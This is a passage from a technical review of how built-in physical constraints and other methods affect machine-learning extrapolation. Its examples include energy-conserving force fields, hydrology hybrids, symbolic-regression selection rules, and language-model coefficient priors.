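Networks A and B are both wrong by 1% everywhere, so a test on individual forces gives them the same score. Network A's forces are the slopes of a slightly wrong energy, while Network B adds a weak anticlockwise push. A particle circling anticlockwise under Network B gains about 6.5% in energy on every lap and has 23 times its original energy after 50 laps. Under Network A, the particle's true energy stays within 1% of its starting value.

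A program can detect the difference without running the simulation. If forces come from an energy, the slope of the x-force with respect to y must equal the slope of the y-force with respect to x. Both slopes are 0 for Network A, but they are −0.01 and +0.01 for Network B.

*The dark side of the forces* (2024) reports such problems in real networks that predict forces directly. Several types of molecular simulation became unstable. Searches for a molecule's most stable arrangement also lost a clear stopping point, because the forces did not come from an energy that could be minimised. The paper recommends using directly predicted forces for speed only in combination with forces that conserve energy.

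In a long simulation, the model itself partly creates the new conditions. As the energy drifts upwards, atoms reach arrangements that are not in the training data, and the force errors there are likely to be larger. A low error on a test set of separate arrangements does not rule this out.

Rotational symmetry is easier to learn from data than energy conservation. A program can make rotated copies of a molecule with almost no computation, because the correct forces rotate with it. In steps of about 10 degrees, a molecule has roughly 15,000 possible orientations, which are hard to learn from a few hundred molecules but much easier to learn from millions. Built-in symmetry should therefore help most when accurate calculations are scarce, and its advantage should shrink as the data and training time grow.

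More data will also reduce violations of energy conservation, but the remaining error accumulates over a long simulation. Errors from an imperfectly learned symmetry can accumulate in the same way and, for example, make an isolated molecule start to spin. Whether data can replace a built-in law therefore depends on the number of simulation steps as well as the size of the data set.

### Matching the constraint to the change

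The table puts the results side by side. Where the sources give NSE, it shows the equivalent NMSE, so lower is better.

| Constraint | New conditions | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water conservation | Larger floods | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| HBV structure | Years with larger floods | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| HBV structure | Random basins, Daymet | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| HBV structure | Whole regions, Daymet | 0.45 | 0.38 |
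| Basin characteristics control one gate | Basins without gauges | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Rescaled inputs | Warmer climate | Higher error | Within about 25% of a network trained there |
| Forces calculated from an energy | Long simulations | Can become unstable | Energy conserved |

The same HBV structure raised the error by 16% in one test and lowered it by 16% in another. In the flood test, the model had trained on each basin and needed to predict an unusually large response, which HBV's stores tended to flatten. In the regional test, the weather was less unusual and the basins were new, so it helped to limit what the network could learn from the peculiarities of the training basins.

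The most effective constraints dealt directly with what changed between training and testing. Rescaling removed much of the shift in humidity, and calculating forces from an energy prevented the drift that builds up over many steps. Water conservation did not determine how water was divided between river flow and other losses, and a record storm changes that division.

The river results do not yet separate the effect of mass conservation from that of the rest of HBV's structure. Testing a mass-conserving LSTM on entire regions withheld from training, with the same rainfall record and training basins as the hybrid, would show how much of the 16% comes from conservation alone.

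## Extrapolating without expert-written constraints

Rescaling the inputs of a cloud model worked because physicists knew how much more water vapour warm air can hold. Often nobody knows what will change, or nobody has time to turn that knowledge into rules. Some methods that need less expert effort choose more carefully among equations a search has already found. Others take their knowledge from another trained model, or leave the prediction unchanged and widen its error bars. A constraint that takes an expert a week to write should outperform these methods to justify the extra work.

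### Matching the data at the edge of their range

Fall and Gaba change only how a program picks an equation from the Pareto front. PySR's score uses each equation's error and length. Their method also compares the equation's slope and curvature at the edge of the training range with those of the data. With one input and 50 data points, it works like this:

1. At each end of the range, the program fits a quadratic to the ten nearest points, which gives an estimated slope and curvature. It refits 200 random resamples of those points to see how uncertain the estimates are.
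2. It calculates the slope and curvature of every equation on the front at both ends.
3. It divides each of the four differences by the standard deviation of the estimate, squares the results and adds them up. Any equation with a total above 9.49 is out.
4. Among the rest, it drops any equation that another one beats on both this total and the training error, then returns the shortest one left.
5. It falls back on PySR's choice if no equation passes, or if the new choice has more than ten times the training error of PySR's.

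Suppose the gas measurements near x = 2 give a slope of 0.11 ± 0.05 and a curvature of −0.07 ± 0.10. An equation with a slope of 0.25 and a curvature of 0.10 is off by 2.8 and 1.7 standard deviations. The squares of these already add up to 10.7, so the equation fails. But x/(1 + x) + (x/4)²⁰, the equation that predicts 91 million at x = 10, has almost exactly the true slope and curvature at x = 2. No comparison at the edge would catch it, but a ceiling on the output would.

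Fall and Gaba tested the method on 20 single-input functions they had built to produce misleading fronts, with five PySR runs on each. The test region began where the training range ended and was equally wide. The new rule beat PySR's score on 15 of the 20 functions (p = 0.041; one fewer win would have given p = 0.12). The share of runs with an R² above 0.5 was 14% with PySR's score and 34% with the new rule. The new rule's median R² was still −0.53, so its typical choice did worse than predicting the mean.

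The new rule gave no overall gain on twenty functions from SRBench. Both rules got an R² above 0.5 in 60% of runs, and the new one did better on 7 functions, equally well on 3 and worse on 10. Fall and Gaba's explanation is that the equations on these fronts often have similar slopes and curvatures at the edge, even when they diverge later.

The local fit can also miss the pattern that matters. In the 2022 competition's function, the quadratic smooths away the ripple, which repeats every 1.14 units, because the fitted points span 4.5 units. The method's own choice was worse than PySR's in three of five runs. The fallback rule restored PySR's choice in all five, including one where the method's choice would have been much less bad.

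### Minimum description length

A rival criterion ignores the edge of the data. Imagine sending someone the measurements by sending an equation first and then the errors it leaves. A longer equation takes more space but leaves smaller errors, which take less. Minimum description length picks the equation that makes the whole message shortest. Fall and Gaba's version, which they rebuilt from a published description, is

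length = (n/2) ln(error) + nodes × ln 11 + (constants/2) ln n

Here n is the number of data points, the error is the mean squared error, and 11 is the number of symbols assumed to be available. With 50 points, the rule accepts an extra node if it cuts the error by at least 9%, or 16% if the node is a constant. With 5,000 points, a cut of 0.1% is enough, so the rule penalises long equations only weakly. On the noisy quadratic, it ranks the ten-node equation above the exponential.

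On the purpose-built benchmark, this rule got an R² above 0.5 in 35% of runs, about the same as the edge-matching rule. The edge-matching rule won 38 runs against it, tied 28 and lost 32. Much of the edge-matching rule's advantage over PySR may therefore come from dropping PySR's score rather than from looking at the edge of the data.

The two rules did well on different functions. Description length won 13 of 20 runs on exponentials added to straight lines, and edge matching won 12 of 20 on sines added to quadratics. A weighted sum of the two raised the share of acceptable runs to 39%. Fall and Gaba argue that the rules must carry different information, because the sum beat the better rule in 20 runs. Their detailed count is less impressive, because the sum beat edge matching in 20 runs but description length in only 7.

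With two or three inputs, the edge of the data is more than two points. One variant checks the ends of each input's range separately. It got an R² above 0.5 in 76% of runs, compared with 77% for both PySR's score and description length, but it fell back on PySR's choice about 40% of the time. Another variant measures slopes and curvatures in ten random directions. It did worse than description length on 16 of 20 functions (p = 0.012). On a flat plane, for example, many overcomplicated equations have nearly the right curvature in any direction.

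### Synthetic data from a teacher model

Where data are scarce, a program can generate more. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* describes a test in which one model, the teacher, learns from the real data and then predicts outputs for new points used to train another model, the student. The program creates these points by randomly shifting the 10% of training points with the fewest neighbours, and adds about one for every nine real points.

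The study used a neural network, a random forest and two versions of PySR, one choosing equations by score and the other by lowest training error. Each served as both teacher and student on six data sets. The extra data reduced the student's error in sparse regions in 52 of the 96 combinations, significantly in 43 of those, and in well-covered regions in 48 of the 96. PySR students improved more often, in 31 of 48 cases. The paper calls predicting in the sparse regions extrapolation, but these regions can lie between training points, so this is a milder test than predicting beyond the range of the training data.

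Invented points labelled by a teacher model contain no new measurements. They pass on the teacher's assumptions, which help only if they are better than the student's. On one data set, using a network as the teacher cut a forest's error by 53%, while using a forest as the teacher roughly doubled a network's error. Training a model on its own predictions changed very little.

The paper highlights one pairing that helped on all six data sets, in which the lowest-error version of PySR was the teacher and the version that chooses by score was the student. If coin flips determined whether each pairing helped on each data set, at least one of the 16 pairings would help on all six about a fifth of the time. Even if the effect is real, a user could just keep the teacher's equation. It is safer to follow the paper's practical advice and train both with and without the synthetic points, then use a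 validation set from the well-covered region to choose between the results.

### Transformers trained on formulas

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can learn to write equations directly from data points. In *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) trained one on random formulas drawn from a grammar and kept the physics formulas for testing. For each training example, a program draws a formula with up to ten variables and 40 nodes, simplifies it, and calculates its value at 50 to 400 points. The transformer learns to write the simplified formula from these points. On a new problem, an optimiser then fits the constants in the transformer's formula.

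Earlier transformers of this kind learned from formulas padded with constants, so that v₁v₂ became c₀ + c₁v₁v₂. These extra constants give a model more ways to fit the training range. In an ablation comparing four versions of the transformer, the one trained on simplified formulas without padding extrapolated best.

The extrapolation test moves the whole input range by a multiple of its width. If training inputs run from 1 to 5, a shift of 128 widths puts the test inputs between 513 and 517. Wang and colleagues count a formula as solved if R² is at least 0.99 there. For 99 textbook physics formulas, with and without 1% noise in the training data, the results at 128 widths were:

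| Method | Time per formula | Solved, no noise | Solved, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New transformer | 11 seconds | 57% | 58% |
| PySR, one-minute limit | 1.3 minutes | 62% | 57% |
| PySR, 30-minute limit | 14 minutes | 78% | 67% |
| AI Feynman | 7.5 hours | 69% | 33% |

An older transformer combined with a tree search solved 97% of the formulas within the training range but only 38% at 128 widths. The new transformer is therefore a large improvement on earlier ones, and it is very fast, but an ordinary PySR run with more time still beats it.

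The transformer did much worse on the 129 synthetic problems in LLM-SRBench, solving 17% in-distribution and 6% out-of-distribution. Its training inputs had mostly been close to zero, while some of these problems use temperatures from 273 to 543, so it was itself working outside its training conditions. Rescaling the inputs raised the rates to 57% and 19%. PySR with a 30-minute limit and no domain rules solved 99% in-distribution and 70% out-of-distribution, which is a demanding baseline for showing that constraints help on this benchmark.

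### Coefficients suggested by a language model

For tables of people or places there may be no neat law to find, and analysts often use a weighted sum of the inputs. Ridge regression fits the weights, or coefficients, while pulling them towards zero. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, pull them towards a language model's guesses instead:

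minimise: error on the training data + (λ/2) Σ pⱼ(βⱼ − μⱼ)²

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of input j, μⱼ is the guess for it, pⱼ is the confidence in that guess, and λ sets how strongly coefficients are pulled toward their guesses overall. If the data alone give a coefficient of 2, the guess is 3 and both count equally, the result is 2.5. Ordinary ridge regression with the same strength would give 1.

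They asked six language models, each with and without a reasoning step, for 50 complete sets of coefficients per data set. The average gives μⱼ. Some versions give all inputs the same confidence, and others give higher confidence where the 50 answers agree. They set λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on four-fifths of the training data and testing it on the rest, without using the new conditions.

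The table shows gains over pulling towards zero on one split of each data set. The gains are reductions in mean squared error for housing and cancer, and for heart disease and diabetes they are improvements in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

| Data | Trained on | Tested on | Training rows | ID gain | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
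| Cancer deaths by county | US South | Rest of the US | 1,106 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary, Switzerland | 242 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | Age 29 or under | Over 29 | 316 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Income | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | – | About 0 |

Averaged over repeated splits, the OOD gains shrank to 7.9% for housing and 2.4% for cancer. For heart disease, the gain in ranking vanished, but the predicted probabilities improved by about 12% on a score that penalises confident mistakes. Only the cancer data show a gain in robustness, because the guesses barely improved accuracy in the South. On the three small data sets, the guesses helped at least as much in familiar conditions, so they mostly made up for a shortage of data.

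Bad guesses can make results worse. Langseth and colleagues tried 48 combinations of language model and method on each data set, and the worst combination always performed below the baseline. For house prices, the results ranged from 2.3% worse than the baseline to 11.2% better. Cross-validation picked a combination with a 2.7% gain, so it avoided the worst guesses but did not find the best. The top two candidates for house prices differed by only 0.06 standard errors, which gave little basis for choosing between them.

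They also corrupted the guesses by shuffling them among the inputs or randomly flipping their signs, and retuned λ each time. The real guesses did significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons. For housing and cancer, the typical corrupted set did worse than using no guesses. Cross-validation can weaken the pull toward a guess that the training data contradict, much as annealing let PG-SR recover from its wrong peaks, but it cannot detect a guess that is wrong only in the new conditions.

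This soft constraint can become a hard one when a language model's answers don't vary. For house prices, one model gave identical answers in all 50 draws for four of the eleven coefficients, so their estimated uncertainty was zero. After a tiny correction to avoid dividing by zero, the pull on those coefficients became 100 million times λ, which fixed them at the guessed values. The predictions still improved in this case.

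The method still uses some expert rules, because the researchers' prompts included hints about the expected signs of the main effects. The tests with spoiled guesses show that the signs matter, but not whether the language model needed to be told them. Four of the data sets are old public benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data.

### Error bars that widen where equations disagree

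Cham and colleagues leave the prediction as it is and set the width of its error bars by how much the 24 equations kept from a search disagree at each input:

σ(x)² = Σ wₖ (fₖ(x) − ŷ(x))²

Here fₖ(x) is the prediction of equation k, wₖ is its weight, and ŷ(x) is the combined prediction, which is usually close to the best equation's prediction. They then take 800 measurements not used to fit the equations and divide the size of the error at each point by σ there. The interval is ŷ(x) ± qσ(x), where q is the value that 90% of these ratios stay within. With q = 1.5, a spread of 0.01 at x = 1 gives ±0.015, and a spread of 0.2 at x = 10 gives ±0.3. The standard method uses the errors without dividing them by σ, so its interval has the same width everywhere.

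With 3,200 points for fitting, a slight advantage in fit normally gives one equation nearly all the weight, and the disagreement between equations disappears. Cham and colleagues therefore flatten the weights until about eight equations contribute. Because of this adjustment, the spread is a practical measure of disagreement, not the probability that an equation is wrong.

Coverage is the share of test points that fall inside their intervals, with a target of 90%. Attainment is the share of problems on which OOD coverage reaches at least 88%, which allows a small shortfall. Basing interval widths on disagreement instead of fixing them raised attainment on the 109 problems. It rose from 0.58 to 0.83 when the language model received only the problem description, from 0.53 to 0.92 when the model also received automatic feedback on the search, and from 0.26 to 0.62 for Ensemble-SINDy, which uses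 no language model.

The feedback improved the equations and cut the median OOD error 40-fold, but attainment with fixed-width intervals fell from 0.58 to 0.53. The widths depend on errors in familiar conditions, which had become tiny. Cham and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the held-out measurements that most resembled the new conditions, but in development tests this lowered OOD coverage from 0.61 to between 0.36 and 0.44.

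Very wide intervals would also reach the target coverage, so width matters. On problems where both methods reached the target, the widths were similar, with median ratios of 1.16 without feedback and 0.98 with it. A score that penalises both wide intervals and missed points showed no significant difference between the methods for either search. The new intervals are clearly better at containing the truth, but it is less clear that they offer a better trade-off between width and coverage.

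A scientist can use wide intervals to see where another measurement is needed, which a single equation can't show. The intervals don't improve the prediction, though, and their 90% guarantee holds only under the training conditions. If all 24 equations have the same error, their predictions match and the interval stays narrow.

Constraints could help with this or make it worse. Removing physically impossible equations before measuring the disagreement would justifiably narrow the intervals. But if the gas equations had to obey the false ceiling of 0.8 and never decrease, they would agree closely at x = 10, and the interval could easily miss the true value.
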